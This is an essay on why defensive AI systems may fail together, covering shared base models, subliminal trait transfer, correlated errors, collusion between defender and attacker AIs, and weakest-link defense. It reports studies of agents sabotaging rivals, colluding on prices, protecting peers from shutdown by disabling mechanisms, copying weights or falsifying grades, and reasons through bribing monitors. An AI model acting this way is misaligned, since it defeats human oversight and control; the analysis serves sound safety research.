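People who don't trust any single AI can use several, so that if one misses an attack or approves a misaligned successor, another may catch the mistake. But the extra systems help only when they fail on different occasions. A company may sell a network monitor, a code checker and an auditor as three products even though it built them all from one base model, so they may fail together.

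*Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from the Australian research group Gradient Institute, calls the resulting danger "monoculture collapse". It is hard to notice because when every system gives the same wrong answer with high confidence, their agreement looks like confirmation and triggers no alarm.

### The arithmetic of common causes

Suppose five defensive systems each have a 10% chance of missing an attack. All five miss it once in 100,000 cases if their misses are independent, but once in ten if they always fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) makes the same comparison for ten safety techniques, where the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if their failures are independent and one in ten if they always fail together.

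Reliability engineers, who study how equipment such as the pumps in a nuclear plant breaks down, often describe the cases in between with the beta-factor model. It divides each system's failure probability, p, into two parts. A fraction β comes from causes that disable every system at once, and the rest comes from causes that affect each system separately. The chance that all n systems fail is then approximately

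βp + [(1 − β)p]ⁿ.

The table gives the chance of joint failure when each system fails 10% of the time. If 20% of failures have a common cause, the first term is 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%, and the second is negligible for five systems. All five therefore fail together about 2,000 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured β for defensive AI.

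| Failures with a common cause | 2 systems | 3 systems | 5 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 5% | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 2.6% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 5.2% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

When β is 20%, the second system cuts the risk from 10% to 2.6%, but the next three together cut it only to 2.0%. Adding more systems cannot bring it below 2%. Halving β would bring it down to 1%, so making the systems less alike would reduce the risk far more than adding a sixth.

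The model is too optimistic in treating failures as accidents. An attacker who discovers a fault the systems share can exploit it every time. If the shared base model has open weights, the attacker can also download it and search for faults in private. A superintelligence would probably be very good at finding them, so a low rate of joint failure in ordinary use would be weak evidence of a low rate under attack.

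### Separate authors, similar mistakes

Software engineers once hoped to make failures independent by having separate teams write the same program. In 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of this idea. Students at two universities, working separately from the same specification, wrote 27 versions of a program for a simplified missile-defense problem.

Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million randomly generated inputs. Individually, the versions were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if the versions had failed independently. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. Some students had made the same reasoning errors, for instance about special cases in the geometry.

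Redundancy still helped, because most of the inputs that made any version fail made only one fail. But although the students had shared no code, the parts of the problem that were hard for one were often hard for others. AI systems made from one base model start with much more in common than the students' programs did.

### How AI systems come to share faults

Two AI systems are most closely linked when they share pretrained weights, the numbers that a network learns from its first, very large body of training data. Later training adjusts these weights but may leave many of the original weaknesses in place, and it may bring out the same hidden tendency in different products. Dung and Mai describe research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to write insecure code makes it behave badly in many unrelated areas. Other researchers have linked this to representations of "evil"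 characters that models learn in pretraining. If a base model contains such a representation, the wrong kind of later training could activate it in every system built from that model.

Models with different weights may still have learned from much of the same data, because most developers train on large parts of the public internet. If public descriptions of a kind of attack are rare or wrong, models from several companies may all fail to recognize it.

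Developers also train models on text that other models have written. In *Subliminal Learning*, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that this can transmit traits the text never mentions. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. Then they trained a second copy of the same original model on the numbers alone. This student named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. When the researchers made teachers misaligned, the students picked up some of the misalignment, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations.

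The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student had different base models. A simplified calculation shows why. If the teacher's weights differ from the base model's by a small change Δ, its outputs differ by roughly JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the base model's outputs respond to changes in its weights. A student that starts from the same base and learns to imitate the teacher moves in the direction JᵀJΔ. The inner product of this direction with Δ is |JΔ|², which is never negative, so the student cannot move away from the teacher and normally moves toward it, whatever the text is about. A student with a different base has a different J, so this guarantee no longer holds.

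Researchers disagree about how widely this happens. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the effect has been found in several OpenAI models and in small models from Alibaba and Google, but attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training only a small set of added weights. If this is right, developers could avoid the problem by training all of a model's weights. The explanation is hard to check for OpenAI's models because the company does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

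When traits pass between models, they are hard to detect. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that student models often acquire the teacher's trait along with related ones, so testing only for the original trait is not enough. According to *Subliminal Corruption* (2025), people may be unable to trace such a failure to a single model. They would then not know which other systems to withdraw.

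Developers also rely on similar alignment methods. Dung and Mai examined seven methods and judged which of seven conditions could defeat each one. Three of the cheapest methods train a model on human ratings, on AI ratings, or on the answers of a weaker supervisor. According to Dung and Mai, the same five conditions threaten all three:

- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
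- Narrow training causes emergent misalignment.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Models generalize from their alignment training in dangerous ways.

Six of the seven methods are vulnerable to dangerous generalization. The exception is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. Dung and Mai expect it to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. They call their analysis exploratory. It consists of judgments rather than measurements, and some of the judgments are about methods that no developer has used in a leading model. Still, it suggests that two companies' AI systems could fail for the same reason even if they were built on separate base models.

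### Spread through messages and shared workplaces

Systems can also become more alike after deployment. Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation describes two ways in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. Agents may influence one another directly, or they may all read the same code repository or website. If something in that repository triggers bad behavior, every agent that uses it may misbehave at about the same time. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) mentions another environmental cause, loopholes in training tasks that reward deception. Companies that buy the same flawed tasks could therefore train their models to deceive in the same way.

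An agent can pass a bias to other agents through messages that never mention the subject of the bias. Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, passed messages along a chain of six agents that all ran on the same small model. They biased only the first agent toward a certain animal, using text that did not mention the animal, and discarded the few conversations in which its name came up. The bias weakened at each step, but it was still significant in the third agent for nearly all of the ten animals they tried, and in the last agent for three.

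In a similar test with three agents, text chosen to make the agents truthful raised their average truthfulness scores by only 0.4 to 1.0 percentage points compared with text chosen to make them untruthful. By contrast, openly telling the model to behave badly cut its accuracy from 78.7% to 63.4%. The experiment is good evidence that unstated influence can spread between agents, but it does little to show that such influence can corrupt a network of defenders.

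Open persuasion had stronger effects. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) told one of six coding agents to spread a belief, then checked whether the others recorded it in their memory files as their own. A belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash and some other models, but not among those on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. A love of whales spread more widely. In one group, the agents set aside their coding task and began designing software to translate whale calls.

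In another experiment, the agents met in pairs and afterwards kept only what they had saved in files. The researchers used messages that asked each recipient to perform an action and pass the message on. Agents that had saved the message in a file that loaded at startup passed it on in 55% of attempts, compared with 17% for those that had saved it elsewhere. At a rate of 55%, a message keeps spreading if each agent carrying it meets about two others.

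Papadopoulos and colleagues consider the present risk real but limited. Harmful beliefs spread less easily than harmless ones, and many messages lost their original meaning as they spread. The same method failed on a simulated social network, where agents were more suspicious and saw many unrelated posts. A superintelligence might write far more persuasive messages than those in these experiments, which were produced by simple trial and selection.

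### Measuring shared errors in language models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. In one dataset, 349 models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with the 13% expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In a second dataset, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the figures were 60% and 33%.

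Having the same developer explains little of this. In the first set, two models of average accuracy with different developers and architectures would agree on about 40% of their shared errors. A common developer adds 6.6 percentage points and a common architecture adds 7.6. Choosing models that differ in both would remove only about a third of the agreement beyond chance. In the second set, a common developer adds just 2.2 points. Accuracy matters more there. Two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average would agree about 13 points more often.

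These figures measure whether two models choose the same wrong answer, but defenders also need to know how often both are wrong at once. If two monitors overlook an attack, it does not matter whether one mistakes it for a software update and the other for a backup. One measure that deals with this is error consistency, which Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, explain and build on. It is

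k = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected),

where "observed" is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and "expected" is what that share would be if their errors were independent. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would match on 82% of questions by chance. If they actually match on 91%, k is 0.5, and both are wrong on 5.5% of questions instead of 1%.

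Goel and colleagues developed a refined version, CAPA, which also accounts for which wrong answers the models favor and how confident they are. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The few models with an unusual architecture provided little evidence that changing the architecture alone would make models' mistakes less similar.

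The similarity also affected how models judged each other. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the written answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges favored models whose errors resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. An AI auditor may therefore be too lenient toward a system that makes similar errors, even if a different company made that system.

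These studies have several limitations. Large question sets usually contain some items with a wrong answer marked as correct, so two models that both give the right answer appear to share a mistake. Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. Both studies rely mainly on multiple-choice tests, and developers have since replaced the models several times. Nobody has shown that today's best models overlook the same attacks to the same degree.

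A newer result on forecasting is weaker than it looks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. But it measured error as the difference between each forecast and the outcome. By that measure, even forecasters who gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors. Part of the correlation therefore reflects events that surprised everyone. The models may also have seen some of the outcomes in training.

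### Shared mistakes and shared aims

Almost all of these measurements concern mistakes. Monitors that share a blind spot are not working against their owners, and engineers can retrain them once somebody notices an attack they missed. A shared unintended aim is much harder to deal with, because retraining may correct only the systems' visible behavior. The systems might also cooperate, although a shared aim does not guarantee it.

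Copies of one model presumably share whatever lasting aims it has. Systems made from one base model may differ more, depending on their later training. Cloud's experiment with misaligned teachers is direct evidence that bad tendencies can spread from one model to another, but mainly when both share a base model. There is little evidence about models from different developers. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models failed in similar ways in AISI's July 2026 tests, but this could have come from similar training or from the tests themselves.

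Dung and Mai's analysis suggests that failures could be substantially correlated even between systems from different developers. If each of five developers has a 10% chance of producing a misaligned superintelligence, and half of that chance comes from a flaw in methods they all use, there is a 5% chance that all five systems are misaligned. Data on today's models can't establish the real share, because the flaw might appear only in much more capable models.

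Anderson describes a danger between a mistake and a lasting aim. A model may behave well in most situations but badly in a particular one, such as when it is stuck on a task and finds a way to cheat. Other copies in the same situation are then likely to do the same, as happened among the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so many copies could misbehave at once without having planned it. Anderson thinks this is less dangerous than coordinated scheming, but that developers underestimate it. Even good evidence that a model has no consistent hidden goal would not rule out this kind of failure.

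### Using models from different families

The obvious remedy is to use models from different families, meaning models not built on the same base model. Anderson recommends this for monitors in particular. Developers usually monitor an agent with a different model, but seldom with one from a different family.

This should remove most faults that come from common weights. It should also block most subliminal transmission, because the hidden associations that Weckbecker and colleagues used are specific to each model. Open persuasion would spread more slowly too. If half the agents in a network were immune, a message would need about four meetings per agent to keep spreading, up from about two now.

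Using different base models would not remove faults that come from common data, common methods or the difficulty of the problem. Defenders may also not know which models are related. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although they knew of no publicly stated connection. A customer who bought both for diversity might have gained almost nothing. Defenders would therefore be safer running candidate models on the same known attacks and counting how often both miss the same one. Such a test can reveal shared mistakes, but not shared aims that neither model acts on during the test.

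The remedy is also limited because only a few developers have models near the frontier. If the attacker comes from one of the four companies that led Epoch AI's index in spring 2026, defenders should not rely on related models, which leaves three model families. Adding a fourth may mean using a much weaker model.

A weaker model can still be the better choice for a second monitor. Suppose the main monitor misses 10% of attacks. A second monitor from the same family also misses 10%, and 80% of these failures have a common cause, so about 8% of attacks get past both. A weaker monitor from an unrelated family, with independent failures, would reduce that share as long as it misses fewer than 80% of attacks. A model some months behind would probably meet that standard against ordinary criminals, but it might miss nearly everything a superintelligence tries, in which case its independence would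 help very little.

Kim and colleagues found that accuracy can also outweigh diversity when simulated employers use language models to rank job applicants. The employers were better at hiring the best applicants when they used the latest models than when they used a random mix, even though the latest models' errors were more alike.

Diversity can even increase the danger if a single misaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe. If five unrelated systems each have a 10% chance of being misaligned, there is a 41% chance that at least one is. With five copies of one model, the chance is only 10%, but all five would be misaligned together. Using several model families makes sense where the aligned systems can stop a misaligned one, for example when each can raise an alarm but none can act alone. Giving every system full control of a power grid is a bad idea. Using more monitors also produces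 more false alarms. If two independent monitors each flag 5% of harmless actions, people have to review almost 10% of those actions.

Defenders can also combine different methods. Gradient Institute suggests human review and rule-based checks. Simple rules can miss a clever attack, but they do not inherit flaws from a language model's training. The institute also advises treating unanimous agreement on an unfamiliar problem as a possible warning. For alignment, Dung and Mai propose combining debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge, with direct changes to the patterns in a network that represent traits such as honesty. They think each method covers most of the other's weaknesses, but both depend on models generalizing safely from their training, and nobody has shown that debate works in a leading model.

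### When a shared base helps

A shared base model also helps defenders, because one repair can protect many systems. If a company runs 20 products on one base model, its engineers can study a fault once and correct its source. Customers who use the model through the company's servers can all receive the correction on the same day, but people who have downloaded an open-weight model must install corrections themselves. With fewer base models, researchers can also examine each one more thoroughly.

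Papadopoulos and colleagues found that adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the agents' instructions made the agents almost completely immune to them. The protection held even when the researchers tried to develop messages that would overcome it. In many cases, a warned agent persuaded the agent trying to influence it to remove the message from its own files, so good behavior can spread through the same conversations as bad behavior.

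But a repair helps only if somebody has found the fault and the systems can still be corrected. People can learn from a shared blind spot that loses a hospital one day's records, but they may not have time to if it lets a superintelligence take control. A misaligned system, unlike an ordinary software bug, might also resist the repair.

The channel that delivers repairs can deliver faults just as quickly. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some at hospitals and airlines. The company withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but people had to repair many of the computers by hand. Sending each change to a small share of systems first makes such accidents much less likely. During an attack, however, the remaining systems stay exposed until the trial ends.

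## Whether defending AIs would resist the attacker or join it

An attacker that finds no blind spot in the defending AIs can still offer them a deal. If they accepted, they would detect the attack and let it through on purpose. Extra monitors, even from unrelated model families, would help only if some of them preferred stopping the attacker to joining it.

### Yudkowsky's case for a united front

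Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, expects superintelligent AIs to cooperate with one another and leave humans out. In a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from AI, he argued that any group of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably act as a single agent, even if people think they are playing the members off against each other. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), partly a response to that list, warns that the AIs might restrain one another like the branches of a government, but that nothing would restrain them as a group in their dealings with humans.

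Yudkowsky argues that an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and another that wants staples could both gain by joining forces against humans. If humans find out what the AIs want, they will switch off both. If the AIs overthrow the humans first and toss a coin for the world, each has an even chance of getting everything it wants. They need nothing in common except that humans are in their way. The bargain fails if their aims are exact opposites, because whatever one gains the other loses, but Yudkowsky thinks nobody has enough control over AI systems' aims to build such a pair.

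The AIs would also need to trust each other. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligences could study each other's code, or predict each other's reasoning, well enough to know whether a promise would hold. Suppose the staple-loving AI designs a machine, and people ask the paperclip-loving AI to check the design. The designer can commit to sharing the world equally with any checker that lets a dangerous design pass. If the checker can work out that this commitment exists and will hold, it approves the design without the two ever exchanging a message. Humans can't join such bargains because they can't predict a superintelligence this well. If they could, Yudkowsky says, they could make a deal with a single AI and wouldn't need several.

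*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying* considers such feats plausible but unnecessary, and expects AIs with different aims to ally without them. History offers some support, since the United States and the Soviet Union fought Germany together despite having little trust in each other. But an AI could ally with humans against another AI for the same kind of reason. Humans would be most attractive as partners while they still controlled most of the world's computers, factories and power plants.

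### Drexler's case that collusion is fragile

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, thinks people can prevent AI systems from colluding by choosing how to arrange them. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that can communicate freely and watch each other's actions over many rounds, especially if it can succeed without all of them. It is hardest among many different systems that have conflicting tasks, know little about their situation and make only one decision each, when any one of them can expose the rest. Drexler published the argument again in 2022 because he had still seen no explicit case that collusion would be robust.

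A hospital could use this approach to check a software repair. It gives the code to ten AI critics from different developers, which were rewarded in training for finding flaws, can't communicate, and don't remember earlier jobs. If each critic has a 90% chance of keeping quiet about a deliberate flaw, and they decide independently, the chance that all ten keep quiet is only 35%. Ten copies of one model might not decide independently. A single report is enough to expose the flaw if people can check it.

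Yudkowsky answered that if 20 AIs much smarter than people would all do better by cooperating, people should not expect to stop them. He also thinks that AIs built to expose one another's deceptions are dangerous to make, since they have to be good at reasoning about minds and deception. Drexler replied that ruling out such a promising approach would take something close to a theorem. He claims only that some arrangements resist collusion, so finding one that fails does not refute him.

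Drexler is right that nobody has shown collusion to be inevitable. However, people who rely on a particular arrangement need good reason to think it will hold, and the lack of a proof that it will fail is not enough. His argument also fits some defensive work much better than other work. A critic that checks one piece of code can do without memory or messages, but an AI that defends a network for weeks needs both and makes many decisions that other systems can observe. Drexler says these conditions favor collusion.

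### What the attacker's offer is worth

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler asks what would make collusion a losing strategy even for a completely self-interested superintelligence. A simple calculation shows what the answer depends on. Let c be the chance that people detect the deal and stop the attack, k the chance that a victorious attacker keeps its promise, and G the value of the promised reward to the defending AI. If the defender gets nothing when people detect the deal or the attacker breaks its promise, joining is worth

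(1 − c) × k × G.

The defender does better by reporting the offer if reporting is worth more than this.

The table uses illustrative numbers, as does this paragraph, to compare the value of joining for three kinds of defender. A misaligned defender values a world run entirely for its own aims at 100. If it shares the attacker's aims, the attacker's victory gives it that world without any promise. If its aims differ, the attacker promises it half the world, worth 50. Reporting is worth 15 to either misaligned defender. An aligned defender values the attacker's victory at −100.

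| Defender | c = 50%, k = 50% | c = 90%, k = 50% | c = 10%, k = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | −50 | −10 | −90 |
| Misaligned, same aims as attacker | 50 | 10 | 90 |
| Misaligned, different aims | 12.5 | 2.5 | 40.5 |

An aligned defender would refuse any offer to join the attacker, because it doesn't want what the attacker would do with the world. But the attacker might trick it into helping. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which an AI agent had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The agent wasn't warned about the lies, but it could have noticed that the reports conflicted. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. A superintelligence would presumably lie much more skillfully than the scripted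 scout in this test.

A defender with the same aims as the attacker joins it unless the chance of detection is above 85%. This defender would help without a reward, so people can't break up the alliance by making the attacker's promises less believable. They have to improve detection or offer larger rewards for reports.

When the aims differ, the defender's choice depends largely on whether it trusts the attacker's promise of half the world. A victorious attacker would have little reason to keep that promise, so it must convince the defender beforehand that it will. If the defender thinks the promise has an even chance of being kept, it joins only if the chance of detection is below 40%, but if it is certain of the promise, it joins at anything below 70%. Inspecting the attacker's weights might not be enough to establish trust, even for an AI that could understand them, because the defender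 would also have to know that the same system would still be in charge after the victory.

People have a similar problem with their own promises, because a misaligned defender may expect them to retrain it once they learn about its aims. This makes reporting less attractive. The size of the reward they must offer also depends on how much the defender wants. An AI with modest aims might prefer a small, safe reward to a gamble on half the world, but one that wants as much of the world as possible would turn down a guaranteed 1% for a 10% chance of half, which is worth 5% on average.

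The chance of detection depends partly on what the other defenders do. If the attacker approaches ten of them and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, each faces a 61% chance that at least one of the other nine will. In the example where the promise has an even chance of holding, this is enough to make a defender with different aims report the offer too. But if each defender expects the others to stay silent, it does better by staying silent as well, so defenders can end up reporting or staying silent because they expect the others to do the same.

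People can influence these expectations by posing as attackers and making offers themselves. If nine out of ten offers are tests of this kind, a defender that accepts an offer has at least a 90% chance of being caught. This works only if the defender can't distinguish the tests from real offers, and current models are getting better at recognizing tests.

### The treaty in AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027* includes a bargain of the kind Yudkowsky fears. In its bad ending, the leading American and Chinese AIs are misaligned in different ways. Their governments let them design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce a peace treaty, but the two AIs secretly build it to pursue a mixture of their own aims, and it later kills nearly everyone. Neither AI has to trust the other to keep a promise later, because both hand power to a successor they designed together.

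In the other ending, the American AI is aligned, and the Chinese one makes a secret deal with it and betrays its own government. This is possible because an AI with different aims may take the best credible offer from either side. The scenario shows why governments should be suspicious if rival AIs propose to build a successor that people can't inspect, though it isn't evidence that real AIs could reach such agreements.

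### Agents that fight and agents that fix prices

Researchers have seen both conflict and collusion among today's agents. In one experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of the same Claude model access to one server and told each to rewrite the same program in a different language. None knew about the others at first. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each of several models, for up to four hours per run. With every model, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed rival processes, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work.

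The copies fought because they had conflicting instructions, even though they shared all their weights. Newer models were much better at stopping the fighting. Mythos 5 ended 98% of its runs in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In many successful runs, the agents removed their malicious code and asked for a human to intervene, which is what a defender's owner would want. But the Mythos models often locked the other agents out before making peace.

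Some of the Mythos 5 truces are less reassuring. In several runs, the agents held a contest, without human approval, to see which version of the program ran best, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. Before one contest, the agent working in Rust looked for performance measures that would seem neutral but favor Rust. The stakes were trivial, but the agents settled their conflict at the expense of people they were working for.

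Anthropic found that AI agents colluded in a simulated market. Three to eight agents sold the same product and paid the same wholesale cost for it, and each had to maximize its own profit. Competition should have pushed prices down toward cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

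This result supports part of Drexler's account. Cutting off messages did not stop the agents from matching prices while they could still watch each other over many rounds, which Drexler lists as a separate condition that helps collusion. Agents that each made only one decision could not have matched prices this way. Similar agents don't always cooperate, though. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, Anthropic's agents all adopted the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment, which cut their rewards.

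Another Anthropic experiment suggests that one honest critic might fail to expose a conspiracy. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favored the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents showed which was right. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, and Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups of other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. A defending AI with proof of an attack could be outvoted in the same way, so its report should go straight to people, without a vote by the other AIs.

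Training can push agents toward either kind of failure. Anderson reports that Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business competition, after Anthropic had trained it to resist hostile agents. Anthropic blamed this training and training on business tasks, and the behavior disappeared when it left both out of the training for Opus 4.8. This is a problem for defenders, whose AI has to resist hostile agents. Anderson also warns that adding an AI grader to penalize collusion may teach agents to hide it if collusion still earns a high reward.

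### Whether models protect other models

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models would protect another model from shutdown when nobody had asked them to. All eight models sometimes did, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The models introduced deliberate errors into their answers, disabled shutdown mechanisms or copied the other model's weights elsewhere. The rate of protection reached 99% in some cases. It was higher for peers that had been cooperative, but models also protected peers they recognized as uncooperative.

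Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) adds that some models assigned to grade a peer changed its scores or saved its weights, but only when they thought nobody was watching. A defending AI that did this could falsely report that the attacker had done nothing wrong. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune that the prompt never mentioned protecting peers.

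The artificial setting may explain some of this. *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes a test in which a fictional company called OpenBrain told Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server. OpenBrain is also the name of the leading AI company in *AI 2027*, so if the model recognized the name, it might have been continuing a familiar kind of story. Toback mentions two possible explanations, that models imitate patterns in their training data and that they apply their safety training too broadly.

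*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication, makes loyalty among AIs look less likely as the cause. It confirmed the main effect in five of the models but found no significant difference between protecting an AI agent from shutdown and protecting a human employee from being fired. The models may be reluctant to harm any colleague, human or AI. That reluctance could still make a defender hesitate to shut down an attacker it had worked with, but it is very different from siding with AIs against people.

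These experiments also provide little evidence about how a model would respond to a bribe, because the other model offered nothing in return for protection. To test the calculation above, researchers would need to give a monitor a real stake in the outcome, let an attacker offer it a share, and vary the chance of detection and the reward for reporting.

### Defenders that obey alone but not together

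Several defenders can also escape human control without making any deal. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, study agents that can act immediately, wait for a human to decide, or switch themselves off. The human knows what an action is really worth but sometimes chooses badly. The agent has only an uncertain estimate, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If β measures how erratic the human is, a lone agent prefers to wait as long as

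|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β).

An agent that is unsure of itself therefore defers, while a confident agent, or one that thinks little of human judgment, does not.

In the main example, two agents each control an advertising campaign. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget between them. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48. With σ and β both equal to 1, the limit is 0.5, so either agent would wait if it were alone.

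When both agents are present, neither waits. The first agent expects a payoff of 0.39 if both wait, but 0.41 if it launches its campaign immediately, because the human can then no longer choose to run only the second agent. Once the first agent launches, the second expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from waiting, so it launches too, which lowers the first agent's expected payoff to −0.10. If both had waited, each would have expected about 0.4.

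Agrawal and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the value of both actions together is the sum of their separate values, but they report that it does happen with several other ways of combining the values. Defensive actions often affect each other, so their values will often not add up this way. For instance, one system might disconnect a server that another is using to trace the attacker.

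An earlier version of the paper has an example closer to defense. Agrawal and colleagues imagine two nations whose AIs detect the same cyber threat. Each nation gets a payoff of 6 if both AIs wait for humans and 3 if both act. If only one acts, its nation gets 4 and the other gets 2. An AI does better by waiting if it thinks the other is more than one-third likely to wait, so some reassurance between the governments could keep both AIs under human control. The agents in these models can't communicate, so the results apply to loyal defenders that distrust each other's plans and don't address collusion.

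### From today's agents to superintelligent bargaining

Today's agents can fight copies of themselves and can collude without exchanging messages. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had also coordinated without permission in tests meant to keep them apart.

It is hard to infer from such behavior how a superintelligence would choose. Today's agents mostly get their goals from their instructions, so researchers can turn allies into rivals by editing a few words. Yudkowsky's argument is about AIs that have lasting aims of their own and can verify each other's promises, an ability none of these experiments tested. The truces between Mythos 5 agents lasted hours at most, and no agent could have gained much by breaking one. They show that agents can find a compromise, but a promise to share the world would have to hold even when one side could take everything.

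Yudkowsky accepts that people might keep relatively weak AI systems from cooperating, but asks how people could use those systems to stop a stronger AI from destroying the world six months later. Drexler answers that the systems could design defenses, plan for attacks and test those plans against each other, while people use their head start to put the defenses in place. If enough of the world were secure by the time stronger AIs arrived, those AIs could do little even if they agreed to work together. The case for defensive AI then depends less on the loyalty of superintelligent defenders and more on how much of the world weaker ones can help secure before a superintelligence exists.

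## The burden of protecting every target

Even if defenders secure most of the world before a misaligned superintelligence exists, it can attack the part they missed. It may therefore win without being more capable than the defenders.

### How small risks add up

Suppose there are n targets whose loss would be catastrophic, and the attacker tries all of them. If each target holds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that they all hold is

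qⁿ.

If each of 1,000 targets holds with probability q = 99.9%, the chance that all of them hold is only 37%. Raising q to 99.99% increases that chance to 90%. To reach 99%, each target could fail in only about one attack in 100,000. If 999 targets each hold with a probability of 99.99% but one neglected target has only a 50% chance, the chance that all hold drops from 90% to 45%.

Break-ins take skilled labor, so few human attackers could try a thousand targets. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) warns that AI could remove this limit and lead to far more attacks. A small water company that has stayed safe because no skilled attacker had time for it would then lose that protection.

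Many real targets run the same software, so their failures are not independent, which can help or hurt the defenders. Suppose each of 1,000 targets holds 99.9% of the time. If they either all hold or all fail, they all hold 99.9% of the time, compared with 37% if they are independent. The average number of losses is the same, but the losses happen all at once, on rare occasions. If the dependence between targets is unknown, the chance that all n targets hold, when each holds with probability q, could be anywhere from 1 − n(1 − q), or zero if that is negative, to q. For 1,000 targets and q = 99.99%, the range is 90% to 99.99%, and the independent case is close to the bottom of it.

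However, many losses at once are harder to survive than one. Suppose a country can cope with losing ten of its 1,000 hospitals but no more. If each hospital fails independently in one attack out of 1,000, the chance of losing more than ten in an attack is about one in 100 million. If they all share a flaw and fail together, the chance is one in 1,000. Using the same software everywhere therefore reduces the risk to a society that can't survive a single loss, but increases it for one that can survive several.

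In January 2003 the SQL Slammer worm used one flaw in Microsoft's database software to infect about 75,000 machines, most of them within ten minutes. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier. In *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, Healey (2026) recalls that the investment bank where he worked in security cut itself off from the internet for a week to patch its systems. He thinks AI may soon make such widespread flaws the main cause of incidents again.

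### Dividing a budget among targets

The arithmetic so far treats q as given, but defenders can raise it by spending more. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island where each citizen owns a wedge of land and builds the dike along its stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest section, so the smallest effort determines the whole island's protection, and extra height anywhere else is wasted. He called this a weakest-link problem and contrasted it with best-shot problems, such as shooting down a single missile, where one success is enough and only the best effort counts.

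On Hirshleifer's island, a rich citizen with a high dike gains more by paying for a poor neighbor's section than by raising their own. The same reasoning supports giving free AI tools to hospitals and volunteer programmers, if the donors can tell whose defenses are weakest.

An attacker can concentrate its whole effort on the weakest target. Game theorists study this problem with allocation games, the best known of which is Colonel Blotto. Two commanders divide their troops among several battlefields without seeing each other's choices, and whoever sends more troops to a battlefield wins it. In the usual version, each side tries to win as many battlefields as possible. Defenders against a superintelligence have a harder task if they must win everywhere and the attacker needs only one victory.

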